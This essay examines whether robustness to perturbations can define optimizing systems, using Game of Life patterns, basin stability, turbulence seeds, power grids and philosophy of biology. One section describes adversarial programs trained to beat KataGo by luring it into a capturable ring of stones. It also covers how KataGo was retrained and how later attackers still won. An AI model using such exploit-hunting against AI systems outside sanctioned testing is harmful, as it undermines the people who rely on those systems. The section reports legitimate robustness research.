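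This seems a better diagnosis than the retraction. The empty board does recover from perturbations that reach it, and the block's board recovers from a distant cell only because most of it is empty. That recovery is due to the empty region, so it shouldn't be credited to the block. But assigning credit this way requires dividing the board into parts, which Flint's definition was supposed to make unnecessary. It also still counts empty space as an optimizing system, though one about as uninteresting as a ball rolling downhill.

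### What a glider survives

The satellite's counterpart is the glider, which Krakovna and Kumar say can be redirected but doesn't return to its original path. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer had already tested how gliders respond to disturbance much more thoroughly in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). He wanted to know which disturbances a glider can undergo and still be a glider, a question that came from a theory of living things as systems that keep producing themselves, not from research on optimization.

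Beer counts the dead cells that touch a glider's live cells as part of the glider, because the glider can move on only if they are dead. The 24 cells just outside them can be alive or dead in $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216 combinations. Apart from rotations and reflections, a glider has two shapes, the wedge and the rocket. Beer tried every combination around both shapes, on an otherwise empty board, and checked whether a glider was there one step later. The surroundings destroyed the wedge in 99.57% of cases and the rocket in 99.87%.

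His breakdown of the survivors makes it possible to compare stricter and looser targets:

| Target after one step | Wedge: surroundings survived | Rocket: surroundings survived |
|---|---|---|
| Any glider | 72,440 | 22,496 |
| A glider heading the same way | 29,432 | 15,456 |
| The same glider as without the disturbance | 8,320 | 15,456 |

Beer regards the wedge as much more robust than the rocket because it survives over three times as many surroundings. With the strictest target, however, the rocket survives almost twice as many as the wedge. The wedge turns back the way it came in 59% of the surroundings it survives. The glider therefore resembles the satellite only under the few disturbances that don't destroy it.

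The percentages weight every arrangement of the 24 cells equally, so on average half of the cells around the glider are alive. On Life boards that have settled down, only about 3% of cells are alive. Cunningham mentions a class of perturbations in which the glider does very well. Gliders move as fast as any pattern can move into empty space, so whatever happens behind one never catches up with it.

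Beer also measures the difference between intervening mid-run and letting a perturbation evolve. In one version, the experimenter resets the 24 cells around the glider at every step, regardless of what the rules would have put there. The experimenter can steer a glider from any of its 16 states to any other in at most four steps by choosing the right surroundings each time. Beer groups surroundings by their effect on the glider and finds 208 five-step histories that start from a given wedge.

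In the other version, the experimenter sets the surroundings once and the rules take over. Only five of the 208 histories can then happen. Of the 72,440 starting arrangements that the wedge survives for one step, it survives 4,458 for two steps, 2,362 for five and 2,241 for more than ten. After the second step, every surviving glider moves as it would have alone. So a disturbance that starts next to a glider and follows the rules soon either destroys it or stops affecting it, whereas an experimenter who keeps intervening can steer it indefinitely. A definition based on contexts would show that gliders can be steered this way only if the contexts contained machinery to do the steering.

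In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) later got the same map of survivable disturbances without trying every case. They worked out which processes keep a glider going and what each process needs from the cells around it. They argue that the limits of a glider's survival come from the glider itself and not from an observer's criterion. That would make "still a glider" a non-arbitrary target. It doesn't help in choosing a class of perturbations, because the map shows which disturbances a glider survives, not which ones it ought to survive.

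### A test of 159,100 still lifes

Beer varied the surroundings of one pattern, whereas Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Life*, varied the patterns themselves. They took 159,100 still lifes with 4 to 42 live cells from a public catalogue and disturbed each in four ways: adding one live cell next to it, adding two adjacent ones, deleting one of its cells and deleting two adjacent ones. They tried every possible position, ran each board for 100 steps and compared the result with the original. A pattern's score for exact recovery is the share of positions for which the original pattern returned unchanged.

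| Disturbance | Best score for exact recovery |
|---|---|
| One cell added | 21% |
| Two cells added | 4% |
| One cell deleted | 100% (the block) |
| Two cells deleted | 6% |

The block has the top score for one deleted cell and zero for the other three disturbances. If it loses two cells, the remaining two each have one live neighbor and die.

*Inflected clips*, the 32-cell pattern with the 21% score, recovers when the new cell appears in its interior. The dead cells there have so many live neighbors that a cell switched on among them dies of overcrowding at the next step. The live cells next to it have only two live neighbors, so they survive with a third. A cell added on the outside makes the whole pattern collapse.

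Across all the patterns, Cika and colleagues found almost no relationship between exact recovery from one type of disturbance and from another. The correlation between the scores for one added cell and one deleted cell was 0.002, and the highest for any pair of disturbances was 0.07. Virtually no still life withstood both additions and deletions.

The ranking changes if recovery doesn't have to be exact. The *tub*, four live cells around a dead one, never recovers exactly when a cell is added, but in 12 of the 17 possible positions the board settles into a boat, which is the original tub plus one more cell. If a result that contains the original counts as recovery, the tub scores 71%, the highest of any pattern. If the score instead measures overlap with the original, the correlations between types of disturbance rise to between 0.17 and 0.45, so a weak general robustness appears. In *Quantifying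 Resilience under Deep Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, Steinmann (2024) still concludes that no pattern is highly resilient to several kinds of disturbance.

People found most of the patterns in the catalogue by running random boards, so the study provides little evidence about what a designer could build.

### Recovering from any single cell

Cunningham described it as an open problem whether some pattern can recover no matter which single cell is toggled, and it still seems to be open. The question must be about patterns with live cells, since the empty board recovers from every such toggle. For a still life, only the cells within two cells of a live one need checking, because a toggle farther away has no lasting effect.

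A Life pattern robust to arbitrary changes would have to be far more elaborate than a still life from a catalogue. Cunningham writes that changing almost anything in a typical Life pattern makes it explode into scattered debris. For the related problem of a pattern that can absorb any single glider, he proposes a wall that collapses in the same way wherever a glider hits it, triggering machinery inside that rebuilds it. A ring of these devices could protect any other pattern from a single glider. But rebuilding would be so slow that a second glider arriving a million steps after the first could still get through.

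Two gliders are enough to destroy ordinary still lifes. In *Unproven conjectures*, a thread on a forum for Life enthusiasts, PK22 (2025) reported that for every still life with up to 21 cells, a computer search had found one or two gliders that destroy it. The same was true of every still life known to arise naturally from random boards. An 80-cell one seemed to withstand any pair until another user found two gliders that destroy it.

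The approach Cunningham considers most promising is a machine that clears the area around it and builds copies of itself there, with walls of debris between the copies. If a disturbance made one copy explode, its neighbors would replace it. Each copy could track its position and stop copying at a fixed distance from the first, which would keep the pattern bounded. The known methods for clearing debris don't work on every arrangement, so some copies would fail even without a disturbance. The design works only if enough copies succeed for their numbers to grow.

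## Typical and adversarial perturbations

On a 100-by-100 Game of Life board, a block survives all but 28 of the 10,000 possible single-cell toggles. It is very robust if a system only has to survive most of the perturbations in a class, but it fails if a system has to survive all of them. Flint's phrase "despite perturbations" allows both readings, and each needs further specification before we can use it to determine whether a system is robust enough.

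The strict reading is the robustness condition used so far, under which $S$ has to reach $P$ after every $d$ in the class $D$. For kicks, $D$ needs a limit on size, $|d| \le \varepsilon$, because no physical object survives kicks of every size. The looser reading is

$$\Pr_{d \sim \mu}\left[S \text{ still reaches } P \text{ after } d\right] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over kicks and $\delta$ is the failure rate we are willing to accept. This version can do without a size limit, because $\mu$ can make enormous kicks very rare, but it can't do without $\mu$. We could say "most" about the block only because we had a finite list of cells and treated them all as equally likely.

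The strict reading matters when an adversary chooses the perturbation. An adversary who knows the system well will pick the worst one available, so the system is safe only if it survives every available perturbation.

### The chance of coming back

*Basin stability* is the probability that a system returns to its target after a random kick. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues introduced it in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (2013) because the usual methods measure only how fast a system recovers from tiny kicks. They estimate it by starting the system at random points in a chosen region of the state space and counting how many runs reach the target.

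One of their examples is a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Trees return water to the air and so make their own rain, so forest cover regrows above a critical level and dies out below it. Suppose the forest regrows at rate 1 and dies at rate 0.2. Above the critical level, the cover $C$ follows $C' = C(0.8 - C)$ and settles at 80% of the area. If the critical level is 20%, and a kick is equally likely to leave any cover from 0 to 100%, the basin stability is 80%. In a drier climate with a critical level of 60%, the basin stability is 40%, but the forest recovers from a tiny kick at the same rate.

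Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 chaotic oscillators, each linked to eight others on average, to see whether the oscillators would synchronize again after a kick. They began with regular rings, in which each oscillator is linked to its nearest neighbors, and rewired more and more of the links at random. The random networks do better on the usual tests, which use tiny kicks, but the regular ones have higher basin stability, which falls exponentially as the wiring becomes more random. Menck and colleagues think this helps explain why real power grids and brains are more regular than the older theory predicts.

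They ran 500 random starts per estimate, which keeps the standard error below 0.023. That is precise enough to compare networks, but it can't establish the strict reading, because even if all 500 runs had returned, a failure rate of 0.6% would still have been compatible with the result at the usual 95% level.

Basin stability also depends on the region from which we draw the starting points. The cubic law from the earlier section on lasting pushes, $x' = -x + x^3$, returns to 0 from anywhere between −1 and 1. Its basin stability is 100% if we draw the starting points evenly from between −1 and 1, 50% if we draw them from between −2 and 2, and 10% if we draw them from between −10 and 10. Menck and colleagues tried a second region for their networks and saw the same pattern, so their comparison doesn't depend on the choice, but a single percentage means little without the region.

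The two readings can give opposite results when a basin is *riddled*, meaning that every point in it has points arbitrarily close by from which the system goes somewhere else. The system then fails the strict reading for kicks of any size, even if a random kick is nearly always harmless. According to *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016), sampling estimates of basin stability remain meaningful when the edge of the basin is a fractal, but become unreliable when the basin is riddled.

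### The smallest kick that works

Under the strict reading, a system's robustness is the size of the smallest perturbation that pushes it out of its basin. Every smaller perturbation leaves the system in its basin, so this size is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the strict claim holds. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, call it the *stability threshold* and compare it to the rating of a bulletproof vest, which covers every bullet up to a certain energy.

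Researchers who study turbulence look for the same quantity. Smooth flow through a pipe can recover from any sufficiently weak disturbance, but a stronger one can make it permanently turbulent. The *minimal seed* is the lowest-energy disturbance that does so. Kerswell and colleagues (2014), in *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence*, describe how to find it. They fix a starting energy, have a computer search for the disturbance of that energy that grows most over a long time, and raise the energy until the disturbance it finds triggers turbulence. In a simulated pipe ten radii long, a disturbance close to the minimal seed was at first concentrated in a small part of the flow, then spread into long streaks and broke up into turbulence.

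*Minimal seeds in the Stokes boundary layer* (Eaves, 2026) calculates the minimal seed for a fluid that oscillates above a flat plate. Only 77% of the seed's energy is in the pattern that grows fastest while the disturbance is still weak. The other 23% helps to pass energy on to a different kind of structure and corrects a mismatch in timing between the early growth and the next stage of the transition. Natural disturbances don't start out arranged like this, but the two may become more alike as they develop. *Upper edge of chaos and the energetics of transition in pipe flow* (2019) cites a comparison by Marensi and colleagues with randomized disturbances, in which the minimal seed came to look more like a natural disturbance over time.

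Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, adapted the method to networks. They looked for the smallest sudden change that wipes out species in models of 59 real communities of plants and pollinators, and the smallest that causes a blackout in a model of the British power grid. Their program first tries random shocks until it finds a fatal one. It then alternates between shrinking the shock and changing its direction so that it stays fatal.

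For a community at Morant Point in Jamaica, the smallest fatal shock drives ten species extinct, all of them in an outlying group that a single link connects to the rest. The shock reduces the numbers in and next to that group and raises the numbers of the other species, which then compete harder with the group. In the power grid, which has 120 nodes and 165 lines, the smallest fatal shock overloads the only line to the seven northernmost nodes by slowing those nodes and speeding up others farther away. The line is already heavily loaded because five of the seven nodes are consumers and two are generators, roles that the model assigns at random.

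Halekotte and Feudel chose to measure the size of a shock by straight-line distance and to disturb only the nodes' frequencies, leaving out the phases because the two have different units. They concede that it's hard to prove that their search has found the smallest fatal shock. Finding a fatal shock proves that the threshold is no higher than its size, but failing to find a smaller one doesn't prove that none exists. Searching can therefore refute a strict claim much more easily than it can support one.

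The two measures can even differ on which direction of perturbation is more dangerous. Klinshov and colleagues show this with a pendulum under a constant driving force, a common model of a generator on a power grid. The pendulum can hang still at an angle, which is the desired state, or spin forever. Whatever the strength of the force, random kicks in its direction are more likely to set the pendulum spinning than random kicks against it. But once the force exceeds about 0.15 in the model's units, the smallest kick that sets the pendulum spinning is against the force.

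### Ten thousand variables

With many variables, robustness to typical perturbations and robustness to adversarial ones can be very different. Suppose a system with 10,000 variables rests at 0, and its basin has a single flat edge at distance 1. The worst perturbation points straight at the edge and reaches it with length 1.

A kick in a random direction wastes nearly all of its length on directions that run parallel to the edge. By Pythagoras, the squares of its 10,000 components add up to $L^2$, where $L$ is its length, so a typical component is only $L/100$. The component that points at the edge varies from kick to kick very nearly as $(L/100)Z$, where $Z$ is a standard bell-curve variable. The kick escapes if this exceeds 1, so

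$$\Pr[\text{escape}] \approx \Pr\left[Z > \frac{100}{L}\right].$$

At $L = 100$ this is the chance that $Z$ exceeds 1, about 16%.

| Length of kick | Chance that a random direction escapes |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | about 1 in $10^{8500}$ |
| 10 | about 1 in $10^{23}$ |
| 25 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 46% |

(The first two rows use the exact geometry of the sphere, because the bell curve is less accurate that far out.) Nobody will ever find the dangerous direction by trying random kicks of length 1.01. Klinshov and colleagues give a general rule for kicks slightly longer than the threshold $\sigma$. With $N$ variables and kicks of length $q$, the chance of escape grows as

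$$(q-\sigma)^{(N-1)/2}.$$

With three variables it simply rises in proportion to the excess. With 10,000, the exponent is nearly 5,000.

A flat edge is a rather extreme case, though. If the basin is a ball centered on the target, random and worst-case kicks escape at the same length, because every direction is equally bad. If it is a cube whose faces are all at distance 1, the shortest kick that escapes still has length 1, but about half of all random kicks of length 25 escape, because the cube has 20,000 faces.

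The gap between worst-case and random kicks also depends on how we measure a kick. Suppose its size is the largest change it makes to any single variable, and a random kick raises or lowers every variable by the same amount $s$. If the flat edge limits only one variable, which must stay below 1, the smallest kick that can escape has size 1, and random kicks escape half the time once $s$ exceeds 1, so there is no gap. But if the edge requires the sum of 10,000 variables to stay below 100, a kick can escape by changing each variable by only 0.01 in the right direction, while random kicks need $s = 1$ to escape 16% of the time. An adversary gains most when many small changes can add up.

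### The ball and the cap

Typical and adversarial perturbations can have different effects even in systems with few dimensions, such as the ball and the bottle cap. Suppose a 100-gram ball sits at the bottom of a valley whose rim is three meters high, except for a one-meter-high notch that spans 10 of the 360 degrees around it. Getting the ball over the notch takes about 1 joule, so it stays in the valley after any weaker push. If it gets a 2-joule push in a random direction, and friction allows it only one try at the rim, it escapes about 3% of the time. Someone who knows where the notch is can get it out every time with half that energy.

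The cap has a notch as well. A half-liter bottle that falls off a table hits the floor with 3 or 4 joules, and the cap usually holds. Twisting the cap off takes, very roughly, 1 joule. Random knocks hardly ever add up to a steady counterclockwise turn, so the cap does very well at keeping the water in under random handling and badly against anybody with a hand. (This grades how well the cap *holds* water. It still won't put any back.)

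In a comment on Filan's original post, AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguished bottle caps from optimizers by how they handle opposition. He imagined a super-intelligent bottle cap that was dedicated to staying on its bottle and had manufacturing arms. He argued that people couldn't expect to get it off, and that it would stay on wherever an ordinary cap does and in many other circumstances. Armstrong concluded that a genuine optimizer does its job in a much larger set of environments, including hostile ones.

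Another commenter asked how he was counting and weighting circumstances. The commenter noted that, under a realistic distribution, boulders outperform individual humans at some tasks, such as staying on the same hillside for a century.

This objection works against a ranking by typical circumstances, but Armstrong's comparison doesn't need one. If the super-intelligent cap survived everything the ordinary cap survives and more, it would rank higher however the perturbations were weighted, but it probably doesn't. An ordinary cap has no goal that a fault could reverse, whereas a super-intelligent cap with a reversed goal might unscrew itself, like the robot that carries its ball uphill. Armstrong's ordering holds if the class of perturbations contains only disturbances from outside the system.

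Resistance to antagonists isn't enough to make something an optimizer either. A steel cap welded onto a steel bottle would keep out anyone without tools, but it does nothing. Armstrong's cap is different because it can respond to each new attack with a new defense. Once someone discovers that twisting opens an ordinary cap, they can open every cap of that type.

Richard Ngo raised a similar idea in his comments on Flint's essay. He recalled that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes several types of perturbation, including random and adversarial ones, and calls a system more agentic the more types it withstands. Ngo couldn't remember where Dennett does this but suggested *The Intentional Stance* (1987). The attribution remains unconfirmed, so it is safer to judge the idea on its merits.

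Withstanding adversarial perturbations is a higher grade of robustness than withstanding random ones when the size limit is the same for both, because a system that survives every perturbation up to some size also survives random perturbations up to that size. With different limits, this ordering fails, since each of two systems can be more robust than the other in one respect. For example, one system might survive every perturbation of length 1 but almost no random perturbation of length 2, while another might fail under an adversarial perturbation of length 0.5 but survive nearly all random perturbations of length 50.

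### Typical for whom?

A bottle cap is rarely twisted while it is on a truck, but over its whole life twisting is about the most predictable thing that happens to it, because people buy bottles to open them. A manufacturer testing caps for transport and a customer who wants a drink would therefore use different distributions of perturbations, and neither would be wrong.

Menck and colleagues avoid the issue by spreading their starting points evenly over a region. They point out that basin stability contains no information about the disturbances a system will meet, and suggest combining it with an uneven distribution where one is known. What counts as an even spread depends on the variables we use, so an even spread isn't neutral. For the forest, with the critical level at 20% cover, basin stability is 80% if every cover is equally likely. It falls to 35% if we instead spread the logarithm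 of the cover evenly between 1% and 100%.

A less arbitrary distribution might be the one that shaped the system. Blumenthal and Reddy (2026), in *Self-organized robustness in mean-field interacting systems*, model a large population of units, such as the cells of a tissue, that must maintain a certain mix of states. Disturbances arrive at random times and reset the population to a mix drawn from a specified distribution. The units can sense the overall mix only through a limited number of shared signals, and the paper works out which signals restore it best on average. The best signals track departures from the target that happen often and those that would fade slowly on their own. As with the forester's fire protection, preparing for the expected disturbances leaves less capacity for handling others.

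On this approach, a tree's typical perturbations would be storms, drought and browsing deer. That seems reasonable, but it means that whether something is an optimizing system depends on its history. If a freak accident assembled a tree physically identical to one in a forest, the new tree would have no typical perturbations. Anyone who wants to predict what an unfamiliar machine will do should also care more about the disturbances it will face than those it has already faced.

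### Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. It would be an obvious example of a system that optimizes for winning.

Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Their program lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack worked even when KataGo searched roughly ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly without a computer's help.

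KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from such games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an updated attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024 the developers added positions from newer attackers to the training data, and the researchers updated their attacker again. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which was searching about 65,000 positions per move. The original attack had higher win rates against undefended versions, so the extra training helped. The shapes that KataGo gets wrong are easy for a human to handle. Later versions of KataGo may do better.

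If the target is a won game and the opponent's moves are the perturbations, then on the strict reading KataGo was never optimizing for winning. But no possible player would qualify on that reading. Go's usual scoring gives White a bonus that includes half a point, which rules out draws, so one of the two sides can always force a win. Even a perfect player would lose when playing the other side against a perfect opponent.

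We therefore need to limit which opponents count, but limiting them by strength doesn't exclude those who target a particular weak spot. Filan relies on a limit of this kind in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, where he says he might count as optimizing to win only against a weaker opponent. This assumes that players can be ranked from weak to strong, and the ring attack is a counterexample. The researcher who beat the superhuman programs by hand isn't better than the professionals who lose to them. A rating summarizes how a player does against ordinary opponents. Like the length of a kick, it doesn't show whether the player is aimed at a weak spot.

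On the looser reading, KataGo easily qualifies as an optimizing system against the opponents it usually meets, which are mostly copies of itself. That distribution of opponents has changed. Before 2022, hardly anyone would have tried to win by letting KataGo build a ring. Once the method was public and people could learn it, players who wanted to beat the program had good reason to use it. The typical perturbations for a system with known weaknesses can therefore change without any change to the system.

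Flint's definition can't rule out that KataGo's real target was narrower than a win, such as "win, unless the opponent surrounds a ring", because a program that aims to win and misjudges rings makes the same moves as a program with that narrower target. Misjudgment is still the better explanation, because the narrower target is an odd one to credit to anything, and KataGo handled rings better after training on more examples with the same aim of winning. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the aim in training belongs to the developers, but we'd accept the same explanation for a human champion with a blind spot. The losses refute a claim about the size of KataGo's perturbation class, which has a gap that games against ordinary opponents were unlikely to reveal, however many were played.

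## Requiring the response to be independent of the disturbance

Philosophers of biology faced Flint's difficulty decades before he did. They wanted to explain what makes a falcon's hunting or the body's control of its temperature goal-directed, without supposing that a future event can cause a present one. They defined goal-directedness as a form of robustness, and their definition, like Flint's, included the ball in a valley. Flint accepts that result, but most of them didn't. One of them, Ernest Nagel of Columbia University, tried to exclude such cases by restricting how a system's response may depend on the disturbance, rather than by requiring the system to withstand more disturbances.

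### Plasticity and persistence

The approach grew out of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to call behavior teleological if the remaining distance from a goal controls it. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target fits. A clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition. Neither does a snake striking at a frog, because the strike is over before any signal from the frog could correct it. Feedback can also make a machine overcorrect, so that it swings wider each time and misses its target. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

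Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), Richard Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) developed this into a general account, often called the *systems approach*, of what animals, organs and machines with goals have in common. It relies on two properties. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it adjusts to changes inside or around it that would otherwise keep it from the outcome.

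Nagel's favorite example was the water content of the blood, which stays at about 90%. When someone drinks a lot or sweats heavily, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

Plasticity resembles Flint's broad basin of attraction, and persistence resembles his "despite perturbations". Braithwaite called the set of circumstances in which a behavior would reach its end its *variancy*. The words "within limits" leave open which perturbations count, as Flint does. Nagel held that a system is more strongly organized toward its goal when it can compensate for a wider range of changes.

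### The equilibrium problem

A marble in a bowl has both marks, since it reaches the bottom from any side and returns there if someone pushes it. A pendulum that friction slows to a stop also has them, because it returns to its lowest point after any gust of wind. In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), the philosopher Mark Bedau called the task of excluding such cases the *equilibrium problem*.

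Rosenblueth and colleagues required purposeful behavior to be *active*, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. This excludes a marble that rolls back after a push, because its energy came from the push. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, so a gull that trims its wings to stay above one spot on a cliff would have no purpose in doing so, which seems wrong.

One could also accept the marble as goal-directed, as Flint would. Nagel objected that nearly every process would then qualify, so the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds an objection about faults. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads five degrees too low, so it holds a house at 25 degrees when the dial is set to 20. The system is plastic and persistent with respect to 25 degrees, so by those two marks 25 is its goal and nothing is wrong with it. Flint can accept this because his definition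 is about where a system tends to go, but it's a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that the thermostat is missing its goal.

Another response is that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau points out that undiscovered forms of life have goals that interest nobody, and that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

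### Independent variables

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, added the condition that the variables governing the system must be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

Let $d$ be how far something has pushed the system off course and $r$ the strength of its response. If these are the variables that matter, every pair $(d, r)$ within some range must be possible. Now put a 5-gram marble in a round bowl with a radius of 10 centimeters. One centimeter from the center, gravity and the slope push it back with a force of about 0.005 newtons, and at two centimeters with about twice that. The only possible pairs lie on the line

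$$r = \frac{mg}{R}\,d,$$

where $m$ is the marble's mass, $g$ the strength of gravity and $R$ the radius of the bowl. The marble can't be one centimeter off center and feel no push, so it fails the condition. The kidneys, on the other hand, could in principle take out too much water or too little at any concentration. That they take out about the right amount is an achievement of the body's organization. This is the appeal of Nagel's idea: a response shows that a system has a goal only if a wrong response was possible.

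Nagel left it unclear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries five readings in turn and finds a counterexample to each.

Bedau's reading S1 requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. He says this excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature, or one that hangs from a drifting balloon, where gravity weakens as the balloon rises. Gravity doesn't determine the temperature of the air or the height of the balloon, so both of these pendulums have two independent variables. But nobody would say that a change of altitude gives a pendulum a goal. Ten kilometers up, gravity is about 0.3% weaker, and the bob swings back to the same lowest point a little more slowly. Most real pendulums are also subject to air resistance or wear, so S1 excludes hardly any real system. Bedau may even be wrong that it excludes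 the ideal pendulum. A swinging bob can have any velocity at any position, so the ideal pendulum also passes if we count position and velocity as the variables.

S2 requires at least two independent *restoring* forces. The kidneys and muscles provide two, while the rubber and balloon pendulums have only gravity. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets S2, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. S2 also seems too strict, because it excludes a heater controlled by a thermostat, which has only one way to correct the temperature.

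S3 adds that the restoring forces must be coordinated. Gravity and magnetism aren't coordinated, so the magnetic pendulum fails, but the kidneys and muscles now fail as well, because each responds separately to the state of the blood, just as gravity and magnetism each depend separately on the bob's position. Bedau also thinks that some complex systems without goals would satisfy S3.

S4 instead requires independence between the deflecting variables and the restoring ones. This excludes all the pendulums, but as the philosopher Andrew Woodfield pointed out in *Teleology* (1976), it also excludes most real goal-directed systems. In a healthy body, the kidneys' output depends closely on how much water is in the blood, and if it didn't, the body wouldn't be regulating its water level.

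I think another problem with S4 is that "deflecting" can mean either the push or the resulting displacement. A gust of wind can strike a pendulum at any point in its swing, and someone can drink a liter of water whatever their kidneys are doing. The pendulum and the kidneys therefore both pass if the push counts, and both fail if the displacement counts, so S4 doesn't separate them on either reading.

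### Taking the system apart

Nagel replied to Woodfield in one of his 1977 Dewey Lectures. Bedau's S5 states the reply as a requirement that the deflecting variables be independent of the restoring ones, *apart from the balance that the system itself brings about*. The activity of the kidneys may therefore depend on the state of the blood, however closely, provided that the body's organization produces this dependence and the laws of nature alone would not.

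His example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

Bedau answers that bowls are no different. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, a displaced marble no longer meets a force that returns it. The structure of the bowl produced the balance, just as the structure of the engine did, so the marble passes S5.

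Nagel died in 1985, before Bedau's paper appeared, but he could have given a good answer. Two variables can be independent only if both still exist and can vary. Unhitching the governor only separates the response from the disturbance, since the engine still has a speed and the governor's arms still have a spread. Shattering the bowl destroys the response, because a marble among the fragments has a position but there is no restoring force left for that position to be independent of.

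This doesn't quite exclude the bowl. If it is made of soft clay, we can reshape it so that the clay one centimeter from the center slopes inward, outward or not at all. The sideways force on a marble there can then take any value within a certain range, so the marble's position and the force on it are independent variables. To exclude the marble, Nagel has to allow unhitching but not reshaping, which means choosing a class of internal perturbations. His condition uses this class in the opposite way from Flint's, because the system has to *lose* its robustness under these perturbations. For example, an engine with an unhitched governor no longer recovers from a change in its load.

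One way to limit which perturbations count is to cut only the path by which the disturbance affects the response. Every part has to stay as it was, and the response still has to be able to act on the thing it regulates.

| System | What we cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | the belt that drives the governor | the valve can be open to any degree at any speed, and still controls the engine |
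| Water in the blood | the hormone signal to the kidneys | the kidneys can remove water at any rate, and still change the blood |
| Marble in a bowl | contact between marble and bowl | the bowl no longer pushes the marble |
| Door with a closing spring | the hook between spring and door | the spring can have any stretch, but no longer pulls the door |
| Foxes and rabbits | the foxes' need for rabbits, by feeding them | any number of foxes can live beside any number of rabbits, and still eat them |

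In the blood case, the cut occurs naturally in people who produce too little vasopressin, the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. They pass many liters of dilute urine a day even when short of water.

With this limit, S5 does much better than the shattered bowl example suggests. The engine and the kidneys pass, but the marble and the door fail because the same contact both registers and corrects the displacement, so we can't remove one function and keep the other. Bedau's pendulums fail for a similar reason, since no cut can stop the sideways pull of gravity or a magnet from depending on where the bob is.

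But the foxes and rabbits meet the limited condition. In many models of predators and prey, the two populations return to the same balance after a disturbance, so they are plastic and persistent as well. Few people would say that foxes and rabbits together aim at a certain number of rabbits. The limited condition therefore isn't enough to establish a goal, though it may still be necessary for one.

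We also have to know where to divide the system into parts. In a simple governor, the balls hang a vertical distance of $g/\omega^2$ below the pivot of their arms, where $\omega$ is the speed of the spindle. This is about 25 centimeters at 60 turns a minute and 18 at 70. The laws of motion determine the position of the arms from the speed of the spindle, just as they determine the force on a marble from its place in the bowl. The arms are independent only of the engine, and only because a belt joins the two. Nagel knew about the belt, but someone examining an unfamiliar machine would have to find a link like it.

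A related difficulty is that Nagel spoke of *known* laws of nature. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel accepted the consequence that whether variables are independent depends on what science knows at the time. Nagel had already noted in 1961 that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they believed that each kind of thing had its natural place. He also left it open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. It would be better to drop the word "known", because discovering a new law might show that we were wrong to call the kidneys goal-directed, but it couldn't change whether they were.

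### Value instead of dynamics

Bedau considers one more condition, S6, taken from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, which requires that the causal connection between disturbance and response not be simple and direct. This excludes the marble, but a system can have a very indirect connection and still have no goal. Bedau's example is a complicated pendulum. It has a steel bob, hangs from a balloon by a rubber band above an electromagnet, and is coupled to a second pendulum. The apparatus is in a chamber without gravity, where a distant waterfall powers the magnet and the temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

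He concludes that the systems approach fails because it looks for a quantity, such as the number of variables or the complexity of the causes, when the difference is one of kind. In his view, the marble's behavior lacks value, because its return to the bottom of the bowl does no good to anyone or anything.

To show this, he leaves the marble and the bowl as they are and changes only what they are part of. In one case, they form an organ of balance in an imaginary animal, which stays upright by keeping the marble at the bottom. In the other, people use them as an instrument to find out how steady a surface is. In both cases, they have a function and belong to a goal-directed system, although the marble moves exactly as before.

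If Bedau is right, no choice of perturbation class could solve the equilibrium problem, because the plain marble and the marble in the organ withstand the same pushes. For something to be good for a creature, he says, the creature must have interests independent of anybody else's. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bathtub, even though the whirlpool needs a steady supply of water to continue.

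But the two cases differ in more than value. The organ belongs to an animal that can shift its feet, grab a branch or get up after a fall, so the larger system withstands many disturbances that a marble would not. A defender of the systems approach can say that the goal comes from this larger system. Bedau replies that being part of a complicated system isn't enough, because a solar system with many moons and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system and still have no goal. That is true, but a solar system doesn't regulate anything in the way an animal does. He needs an example of a larger system that recovers as well as an animal does but benefits nobody, and he doesn't give one.

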